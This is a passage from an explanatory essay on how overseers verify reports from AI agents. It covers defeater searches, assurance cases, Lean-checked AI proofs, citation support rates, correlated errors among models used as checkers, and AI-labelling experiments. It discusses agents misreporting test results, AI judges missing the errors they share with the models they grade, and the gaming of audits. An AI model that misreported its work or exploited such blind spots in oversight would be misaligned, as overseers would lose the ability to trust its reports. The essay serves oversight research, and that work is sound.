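The reviewer is like the nursery worker, because the company employs the reviewer to find out such things. That supports Goldberg's view, at least when the log is one click away. But Pollock's side can agree that the reviewer was careless to approve the release, even if the belief behind the approval was justified. In practice, the reviewer needs to know when looking is worth the effort.

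Let *p* be the chance that there is something to find that would stop the release, *d* the chance that a search would find it, *H* the loss this would prevent, and *C* the cost of searching. Looking is worthwhile when

*p*·*d*·*H* > *C*.

Suppose reading the log costs £10 of the reviewer's time and would reveal 80% of serious problems, and 1% of reports have one. If a bad release would cost £50,000, the search is worth £400. If the change only corrects a spelling mistake, and an error would cost £100, the search is worth 80p. High stakes can therefore require a search even when the reviewer has no particular doubt.

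The reviewer can use the same calculation to decide when to stop. If the first search finds nothing, the chance of a serious problem falls from 1% to about 0.2%, so a second, equally good search is worth about £81. A third is worth £16 and a fourth only £3, which is less than it costs. These figures assume that each search has a fresh chance of finding what the others missed, so the reviewer would have to look in different places. More searches are worth doing if each one costs less, and *CoDefeater* (2024) explores using language models to find defeaters. If the model version that wrote the report also does the search, it may miss the same things it missed when writing.

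### Making the search a procedure

Engineers who build aircraft or nuclear plants often have to present an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out a method that includes searching for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Engineers must search until their confidence is indefeasible, meaning that they have considered every credible doubt and are confident that none remains that could change the decision.

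The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone with a concern attaches a doubt to the relevant claim, evidence or reasoning step. It can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here".
2. The software then treats the affected claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the system is safe.
3. Someone investigates, and either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a specific defeater with an argument of its own.
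4. If the defeater is correct, the engineers change the argument and perhaps the system. If it is wrong, they record why and keep it for later readers. They can refute it with a second defeater aimed at the first, much as Simon answered Herbert.
5. The engineers may accept a doubt they can't remove if they can show that the risk is small enough. They also have to add such risks up. Bloomfield and Rushby say that ten minor ones might be acceptable but not a hundred.

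Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain that the software assumes each reasoning step is sound until someone attaches a defeater. This resembles the anti-reductionist's default of trust. But they also want developers to raise doubts deliberately, to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They say much less about how to search for these doubts, which they leave to a separate document, so developers may resolve every recorded doubt and still miss the important one.

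*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI systems and proposes a way to prioritize defeaters for investigation, since new threats can emerge after deployment. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, argue that defeaters need provenance too. They reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers document defeaters inconsistently, which makes it easier to game an audit and project false confidence. Their card records who raised a defeater, how they found it, which version of the system it concerned, why anyone dismissed it and what risk remains. They have tried the card on two case studies but have not yet tested it with users. Recording the version seems especially useful for AI agents, because a doubt that engineers rightly dismissed for one model may be serious for its successor.

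Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on an imaginary robotics company deciding whether to let an AI coding agent write code for robots that work alongside people. They found that the company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which AI developers do not currently supply to customers. They also warn that AI-generated safety documents can look coherent without anyone understanding them.

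The payments company could keep a short list of doubts that someone has to resolve before approving a major change, and it doesn't need a full assurance case for every release. The doubts would be whether the tests ran, whether they ran on this code, whether the number of tests has fallen and whether the signing key is still valid. The answers should come from the test runner's log and the company's record of keys, because an agent that misreported the tests could misreport the answers too.

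## Checking the content by means that do not depend on its author

A reviewer who reruns the 412 tests no longer has to rely on the agent's report of the result. Suppose a rerun always confirms a true report and wrongly confirms one false report in 1,000. If the rerun confirms this report, a reviewer who started at even odds should be 99.9% confident that it is true. One who started at 98.7% because of the agent's record should be 99.999% confident. Even a report with only a 5% chance of being true, such as one from the attacker who forges clean reports, would rise to 98%. The rerun therefore reduces the difference that knowing the author could make to the reviewer's confidence from more than 90 percentage points to less than two.

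How little the author matters therefore depends on how rarely the check would confirm a false claim. Mathematics has some of the strictest checks.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof in enough detail for software to check every step. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the language's design as a small trusted program, called the kernel, that checks untrusted proofs. A model can find a proof by any method, including guesswork, and the kernel checks it by the same rules it applies to a professor's proof.

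One recent example is a result about multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ multiplications, and mathematicians had long wanted to know the smallest exponent any method can reach, which many expected to be 2. In November 2026 an OpenAI system proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, and OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean. Within two weeks Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported a rebuild of all 592 files behind the formal proof. Two separately written checkers accepted the proof.

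People have also confirmed part of the result without Lean. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, lists several mathematicians who found their own proofs that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote out a concrete method. Anyone who follows one of these arguments doesn't need to rely on OpenAI's reputation to believe this part of the result.

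In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers, all with "OpenAI" as the author, and later withdrew three because of a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof. A reader who judged the papers only by their author would have trusted those three as much as the rest.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement means what its readers think it means.

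Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics, gives a two-line attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. This is false, despite looking right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That slip does little harm because Lean would reject any proof of the misstated theorem. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. If someone had typed a condition that no number can meet, such as *n* being both above 3 and below 3, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of "Fermat's Last Theorem".

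A competent reader can check two lines, but some statements rest on many definitions. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large branch of algebra. The definitions needed just to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The post argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable up to a point, since a mistake in one of the listed groups would probably make the theorem false and so unprovable. But a successful proof wouldn't rule out a mistake that made the theorem weaker.

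Sometimes the formal statement openly differs from the paper's main theorem. Xena counts 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but readers have false assurance if they believe the main theorem because the paper "comes with Lean code". Even for the 9/4 result, Maier notes that the formal version covers the exponent but leaves out methods that use division and the paper's exact bound for each size of grid.

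The checker also may not cover the written argument. OpenAI also announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not match the one in ordinary mathematical prose. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a step. Anyone reusing a step from the written proof therefore has to check it separately, though such a mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the theorem if the formal statement is right.

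Finally, somebody has to run the check. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code exhausted his computer's memory. He declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. He also ran the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. So an unknown author may still be a reason to carry out a check cautiously, even when the result won't depend on who the author is.

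The checker could be faulty too, and Lean has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through. The remedy is to test the checkers. Lean Kernel Arena runs different checkers on invalid proofs and ranks them first by how many of those proofs they wrongly accept. Comparator, a tool described on Reservoir, Lean's package index, checks a proof against a stated theorem and a list of permitted axioms, and can also run a second kernel.

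### A proof that passed and a dispute about credit

Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI produced a Lean proof that it is, and a committee of five experts examined the proof. On 3 November 2026 the committee said it was checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

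Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported the outcome three weeks later in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They wrote that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, so the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

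The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean could not have detected this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the ideas in it. Credit depends on where the ideas came from, so people have to compare the proof with earlier papers and ask what the system had access to. Checking the content established that the theorem is true, but its authorship remained in dispute.

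In the First Proof Project's *Third Batch* (2026), about 30 experts graded AI solutions to ten research problems without knowing which system had written them. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

### Whether a machine check is just another authority

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

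Most people who believe a Lean-checked theorem are relying on someone's word, such as a press release, that the check took place. But they no longer have to trust the author, who may have no record in the field. Instead, they trust whoever ran the check and the checker itself, which many people have tested. A reader who doubts the result can run the check again on a big enough computer.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object more broadly in *The Industrialization of Noise*, where they call OpenAI's 722 papers "industrial pollution" and warn that human attention cannot keep up. Since the 1970s they have argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. This is a strong argument about understanding and about who has to sort through the papers, but a much weaker one about truth, since a proof that nobody has understood can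 still be valid. An overseer who only needs to know whether the theorem holds can rely on the check, but building on its ideas requires somebody to understand them.

### Tests, citations and samples

Few AI outputs can be checked as conclusively as a proof. Rerunning the 412 tests is a good check on the reported count but a weaker check on whether the software works. If the agent wrote both the tests and the change, it may have overlooked the same problem in both, and the reviewer is unknowingly relying on the author again.

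Citations also seem to let a reader check a research report without relying on its author, because the reader can open the sources. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such citations are. The researchers gave 130 research questions to agents built on 14 models. Ordinary software extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page. The researchers then checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. An AI judge made the last two checks, and people reviewed between 50 and 100 of its judgements to calibrate it.

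For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When the researchers let an agent search more by raising its limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The other claims may still be true, because a claim failed if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may involve sentences that the citation was never meant to support. Newer models may do better. Still, a reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages learns little about the claims, because the links nearly always lead to relevant pages. A supported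 claim is also only as reliable as the page it came from, which has its own author.

Reading every source may take too long, so the reader might check a random sample. Suppose a report has 40 cited claims and the sources fail to support eight of them. Checking five at random gives a 69% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one claim is unsupported, the chance is 12.5%. Spot checks are therefore a good way to detect careless work, but they will usually miss a single serious error. What the reader can infer about the other 35 claims also depends on where they came from. If one agent wrote the whole report by the same method, five good citations are some evidence about the rest, but if a developer pasted in half of it from elsewhere, they may be no evidence about that half.

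Some judgements, such as that a change is safe to release or a forecast of next year's fraud losses, cannot be checked directly when the decision is due. The reviewer can check parts of the reasoning, for example whether the change touches stored card numbers or whether the company can reverse it quickly. For the rest, the reviewer has to rely on how reliable the source has been on similar judgements, or on what other sources conclude.

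### When two sources agree

Suppose a claim starts at even odds and two sources, each right 90% of the time, both accept it. If their errors are independent, they both accept a true claim 81% of the time and a false one 1% of the time. The probability that the claim is true is then 0.81/0.82, or about 99%. If they always err together, the probability is 90%, the same as with one source.

Most pairs fall somewhere between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept the same false claim:

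*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)·*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between those errors. The table gives the results for the two 90% sources, assuming that their errors on true claims are equally correlated.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that an agreed claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% |
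| 0.3 | 95.8% |
| 0.5 | 94.0% |
| 1 | 90% |

Goldman's advice to novices included checking whether other experts agree, but he warned against simply counting how many do. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. The followers would agree just as readily if the guru were wrong, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Goldman held that a second expert's agreement adds weight only if, given what the first expert believes, the second is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false.

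A second agent can provide a useful check without starting from scratch. Suppose it reads the first agent's report, reruns some of the tests, and endorses 98% of true reports but only 20% of false ones. Its endorsement would raise a reviewer's confidence in the report from 90% to about 98%. If it endorsed every report, its endorsement would not change the reviewer's confidence, however different its model was from the first agent's.

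Language models appear to share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of this may be due to questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, but agreement between models would be just as misleading in those cases.

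Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is awkward for an overseer, who would naturally choose two good models to check each other. A model acting as judge also tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the same mistake.

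Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different families helps. They used 15 models with public weights and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

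The formula helps explain why. With two sources that are each right 90% of the time, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 raises confidence in an agreed claim from 95.2% to 96.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one source with one that is right 97% of the time raises it to 97.7%. A more accurate checker can therefore increase confidence more than a less correlated one. Adding more checkers of the same sort may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

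They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The overseer asks both models about a claim and, separately, its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the overseer can't distinguish them from two models that are right, so the method gives only a minimum number of shared errors.

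Provenance is therefore useful again when an overseer relies on agreement between reports. Logs can show that two reports came from the same model version, or that the agents behind them read the same web page or tested the same outdated copy of the code. Product names are less informative. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An overseer who counted them as separate sources because they had different makers would have given their agreement far too much weight.

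### Dividing effort between the author and the content

A false report can reach the reviewer because someone else wrote it under the agent's name, or because the agent itself was wrong. With *a*, *r*₁ and *r*₀ as before, the chances are (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*₀) and *a*(1 − *r*₁). Authentication can stop only the forgeries. Checking the content can stop both, but only the share *d* that the check detects. If acting on a false report would cost *H*, authentication is worth at most

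(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*₀)·*H*,

and checking the content is worth

*d*·[(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*₀) + *a*(1 − *r*₁)]·*H*.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of forgery, forged reports are right half the time, the agent is right 98.7% of the time, and a bad release would cost £50,000. Authentication is then worth up to £500. A rerun that catches 95% of false reports is worth about £1,080 and costs £20, so it is plainly the better use of effort. Once the rerun has confirmed the report, authentication is worth only about £25, which justifies an automatic signature check but not an hour spent searching a provider's logs.

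The answer changes if the only available check is a specialist's inspection that costs £400 and catches a fifth of false reports. With the same error rates, the inspection is worth about £227, so the reviewer should skip it and authenticate the report.

As a rule, the overseer should start with whichever check offers the greatest benefit after allowing for the effort it takes, then work out what the other would still add. For the change to the settlement database, the reviewer should first rerun the tests to settle the count, then spend the remaining time on the claim "safe to release", which no test settles. To judge that claim, the reviewer needs to know how often this agent's assurances have proved correct, and whether the second agent that agrees with it runs on the same model.

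## Telling human readers who the author is without misleading them

At the payments company, a release manager decides when each change goes live. She sees the test report but not the reviewer's logs or calculations. At the top of the report are a green tick and the words "Verified authentic". The company's software adds this label whenever the signature is valid, so it correctly identifies where the report came from. But the manager could easily take it to mean someone has verified the test results.

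Authorship labels are becoming more common, partly because Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose some kinds of AI-generated content. A useful label makes readers more likely to believe true statements or less likely to believe false ones. A label that makes them believe everything more, or everything less, changes their trust without improving their judgement. Several experiments can't distinguish these effects because they don't include both true and false items.

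### The browser padlock

For years, web browsers showed a padlock next to the address of any site that used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between the browser and the site. The padlock meant that the browser had a secure connection to the domain in the address bar, so nobody in between could read or alter the data. It was no evidence that the site's owner was honest, because a criminal who registered a domain name resembling a bank's could get a padlock too.

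Google redesigned the padlock icon that Chrome showed for HTTPS sites in 2016, after finding that many people misunderstood it. In a 2021 study, still only 11% of participants understood its precise meaning. Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the "lock" icon for HTTPS-secured sites* quotes the Chrome team's view that this misunderstanding "is not harmless". Nearly all phishing sites, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords, use HTTPS and therefore displayed the padlock. According to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, Google added that the FBI and many other organisations had published guidance that the icon didn't indicate a safe site. The 11% figure doesn't show how many participants thought the padlock meant "safe", because they could have misunderstood it in other ways, but the guidance suggests that this mistake was common.

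The padlock also became less informative as HTTPS spread. TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning* reports that 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS in 2013. Ten years later, more than 95% of the pages Chrome loaded on Windows used it. If 95% of honest pages and 95% of phishing pages show a padlock, seeing one is no evidence that a page is honest.

Google announced that in September 2023 Chrome would replace the padlock with an icon that people associate with settings, partly because the new icon doesn't suggest that a site is trustworthy. Google had already tried a better drawing of the padlock. The tick on the test report has the same weakness as the padlock, since a reader can't tell from it what somebody checked.

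### Provenance labels on news pictures

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) tested Content Credentials, the C2PA records of a file's history, on 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each participant saw six previews of news articles with pictures. Three came from an outlet that people in their country tend to trust, such as BBC News, and three from one they trust less, such as *The Sun*.

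The researchers randomly assigned each set of three pictures to one of four conditions: no label; only the Content Credentials logo; a label giving details such as the photographer, date and place; or a full panel that also described how the picture had been verified and edited. Participants gave ratings on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher the ratings were in the other three conditions than with no label.

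| Label | Clarity about the picture's origin and history | Credibility of the outlet's pictures | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.37 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Source details | +1.51 | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full panel | +2.01 | +0.77 | +0.50 |

People clearly learned something about the pictures from the detailed labels. But the trust question was whether they generally trusted information from the outlet, and knowing who took a photograph is very little evidence about that. Even the logo, which showed only that provenance information was available, raised trust slightly overall, though not in the United States.

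The experiment can't show whether the labels raised trust more in truthful pictures than in misleading ones, because Trattner and colleagues used only stock and editorial pictures and deliberately left out generated ones. A misleading picture with valid credentials might have gained just as much trust. The researchers also made up label details they couldn't find and put the same kind of placeholder text in every section on edits, so the rise in trust can't have depended on the editing history being accurate.

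Less trusted outlets gained slightly more from the labels. Trattner and colleagues present this as an opportunity for these outlets to build trust. The result is less welcome if an outlet has a low rating because its articles are inaccurate, since labelling its photographs would not correct the articles.

They also cite an earlier social media experiment by Feng and colleagues (2023) with more mixed results, in which provenance labels helped people detect manipulative content but also reduced their trust in credible sources. The difference may be because a label on manipulated content can reveal something unfavourable, whereas the labels on the news pictures contained only reassuring details.

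### "AI-generated" labels on true and false content

Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025) did include false claims in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. The 1,354 participants, in the United States and the EU, saw 24 simulated social media posts, each with a picture and a claim. Half the pictures were AI-generated and half were human-made, and half the claims with each kind of picture were true. One group saw no labels, one saw the label "AI-generated" on every AI picture, and one saw labeling that was wrong on a third of the posts.

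Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 82.1% of the time without labels and 84.9% of the time with them. But labels also made participants less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures, such as real photographs taken out of context. Overall, the groups with labels believed 41% of true claims, compared with 43% in the group without them, and both believed 28% of false claims. Labels therefore made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

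In *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, Koltermann (2026) quotes Höltervennhoff's conclusion that people become "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". Three-quarters of the participants who saw the labels still wanted them on real platforms, so a label's popularity is poor evidence that it helps.

In this experiment, an ideal reader would have ignored the labels when judging the claims, because a claim was equally likely to be true with either kind of picture. Real feeds may be different. Suppose that 90% of claims with ordinary photographs are true, but only 60% of claims with AI pictures are. A reader who can't check a claim should then be less confident in it after seeing an AI label, even if the claim is true. Lower belief in true labelled content is therefore not always a mistake, but it is one when the loss of confidence is larger than the real difference in reliability,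 or when the reader could have judged the claim directly.

The researchers also wrote the true claims with AI pictures by changing captions, because they couldn't find enough real posts of that kind. This suggests that such posts were rare at the time, so some suspicion of labelled pictures may have been a sensible habit that participants already had.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes a larger project with a similar result. In two survey experiments, 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic, as intended, but also reduced people's belief in the posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

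Labeling a whole article as AI-generated may have only a small effect on readers. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. The participants came from a panel recruited through randomly selected addresses, so they should represent the British public better than volunteers on a survey website would. About half saw a statement at the end of the article that ChatGPT had generated it. These participants rated the article's accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale than the others did, and were slightly less interested in learning more about the policy.

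The experiment didn't include a false version of the article, so it can't show whether the label improved anyone's judgement. The results imply that the label lowered accuracy ratings by roughly 0.24 points among people who hadn't first read a short explanation of generative AI and 0.08 among those who had, which suggests that part of the loss came from unfamiliarity. Wang and colleagues ran the survey in mid-2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the loss could well be smaller now.

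In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang had GPT-4 write eight posts about food and health in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Four were accurate and four were false. Each of 433 participants rated the credibility of all eight, some with a red warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The warning lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of false ones.

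Lin and Zhang suggest that their participants associated AI with objectivity, which made false but factual-sounding posts more convincing. They point to favourable attitudes towards AI in China, although they didn't compare countries. The way they chose the posts allows another explanation. After a preliminary test, they kept accurate posts rated above 3.5 and false posts rated between 1.5 and 2.5. If the warning made participants less sure of their own judgement, their ratings of both kinds would have moved towards the middle of the scale. That would produce the same pattern even if nobody associated AI with objectivity. The study used only eight posts on two topics, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

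Whichever explanation is right, none of these experiments supports using an AI label as a warning that content is false. The label on the test report should identify the agent as an AI system because the manager may need to know who wrote the report, but the label won't help her tell whether a count is correct.

### What readers conclude from a missing label

Labels can also affect how people judge unlabeled items. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this with warnings on false news headlines, in two experiments that MIT News reports involved 6,739 Americans. When some false headlines carried a warning, people found the headlines without one more believable, presumably because they thought someone had checked them. In the first experiment, warnings lowered belief in the headlines they were attached to by about 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised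 belief in unmarked headlines by about 0.011.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect with AI labels. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six with genuine photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the event in each image had really happened.

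Both labels lowered these ratings by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the harsher word made no detectable difference. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth of the size of that drop. The rise was clearest for genuine photographs, at 0.024. For unlabelled AI images it was 0.011, which could easily be due to chance. The main risk of partial labelling is that people will believe unlabelled AI images more, and this experiment was too small to establish whether they did.

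A small effect on unlabelled images could still matter if most AI images have no label. Let *L* be the share that does. Using the overall figures from Pawelczyk and colleagues, labels would reduce the average belief in AI images only if

0.091·*L* > 0.019·(1 − *L*),

which requires *L* to be above about 17%. If a platform labelled only one AI image in ten, its users might believe AI images slightly more on average than if it labelled none. This assumes that the effect on unlabelled images is the same however many labels people see, which the experiment didn't test. An occasional label might well have less influence.

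However, *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments with political images in which seeing labelled AI images had almost no overall effect on whether people thought later unlabelled ones were human-made. In the paper's analysis, earlier labels made an unlabelled image seem more authentic but also made people more suspicious of images generally, and these influences largely offset each other. If that is right, small differences between experiments could determine which influence is stronger. For example, Höltervennhoff and colleagues told the participants who would see labels that the platform had a system for flagging AI images, which gave them a reason to treat a missing label as informative.

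*It Works When It Works* also found that labels had no effect on whether people thought the images were truthful, which seems to conflict with the German result. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether the event in the picture took place, and learning that a computer generated the picture removes most of the reason to believe it did. The picture's origin matters less when the question is whether a caption or political message is true, because a true statement can have a generated illustration.

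A reader who trusts a post because it has no AI label first infers that a person made the picture, then infers from this that the claim is true. In the group that saw only correct labels, the first inference was always right, yet people still became more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. In the group that saw some incorrect labels, the first inference could also be wrong, and participants were less likely to reject false claims with AI pictures than people who saw every AI picture labelled. Better detection of AI images would therefore prevent only some of these mistakes.

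Pennycook and colleagues found that when they put "Verified" tags on true stories, warnings on other headlines no longer made unmarked stories more credible. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that a label such as "Human-made" might similarly stop people from assuming that unlabelled images are human-made. But this label could repeat the padlock's problem. The "Verified" tag meant that someone had found the story to be true, while "Human-made" would be accurate even on a photograph with a false caption.

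### Whether labels make a message less persuasive

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured the opinions of 1,601 Americans before and after each read one message supporting a policy. GPT-4o wrote a message for each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote their message, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

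Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made no significant difference, although nearly 95% of the people who saw it believed it. Compared with no label, it raised support by an estimated 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label could therefore have removed a small part of the message's effect, but probably no more than a fifth. Compared with the label naming a human expert, the AI label lowered support by an estimated 1.04 points (−2.89 to 0.80). Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

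Wang and colleagues also found that their ChatGPT label had no significant effect on support for universal basic income. Unlike them, however, Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy either. Their label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some of the doubt that mentioning ChatGPT alone would cause. The British participants were also reading what looked like a news page, where they probably expected a journalist's work. Among the American participants who saw no label, 31% thought that an AI system had written the message, so the label changed fewer people's beliefs about authorship than it might seem.

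Whether a label should make a message less persuasive depends partly on how much of the message readers can assess for themselves. Rejecting an argument they can assess because of who wrote it would be the genetic fallacy. But these messages also cited evidence and expert endorsements, which most participants probably took on trust, so the author's reliability was relevant to those parts. The experiment doesn't show whether participants had good reason to trust an AI model as much as a human expert. It also covered only four policies that few people had strong opinions about, and its messages were accurate and calmly argued. A label might matter more on a message full of personal stories, or on one from a system that readers know to be unreliable.

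A label is therefore unlikely to counteract a persuasive report. If the agent has given the release manager three confident paragraphs on why the change is safe, the words "written by AI" above them may not make her any more careful.

### What disclosure costs the person who discloses

A label can also affect what readers think of the person who used the AI system. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, studied this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the business technology site Verdict. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

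Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. These results measure trust in the people who disclosed, not the quality of their grading or designs, so they can't show whether the lost trust was deserved.

People lost even more trust when someone else exposed their use of AI. Even so, someone who cares only about being trusted may prefer to keep quiet. If disclosure lowers trust by *D*, exposure lowers it by *E*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, silence loses less trust on average when *q*·*E* is less than *D*. If disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure by 25 (an invented figure), silence loses less whenever the chance of exposure is below 64%. Where disclosure is voluntary, the people who label their work will tend to be unusually honest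 or unusually likely to be caught, and a missing label will be weak evidence that nobody used AI. The payments company avoids this problem by having its software attach the label to every report.

The amount of detail matters too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested disclosures of AI use in news writing and measured trust with questionnaires and subscription rates. A detailed disclosure lowered trust, but a single line didn't. In the experiment on news pictures, by contrast, the most detailed labels raised trust the most. The kind of detail may explain the difference, since the picture labels covered photographers, places and verification, while the detailed news disclosures gave more information about how a newsroom had used AI.

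Both kinds of disclosure in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* also led more readers to check the article's sources, and the detailed kind had the larger effect. A reader who checks a source depends less on the author, so an overseer could consider this worth the loss of some trust, though a newspaper might not.

About two-thirds of the participants preferred the detailed disclosure. Most of those who preferred a single line wanted the option to open more details when needed. A single line with optional details would also suit the test report.

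### Rewriting the label on the test report

The old label reads "Verified authentic". "Verified" is accurate only about the signature, and the release manager has no way of knowing that. A better one-line label would be:

> Sender confirmed. Test results not checked.

If the manager opens the details, she could read:

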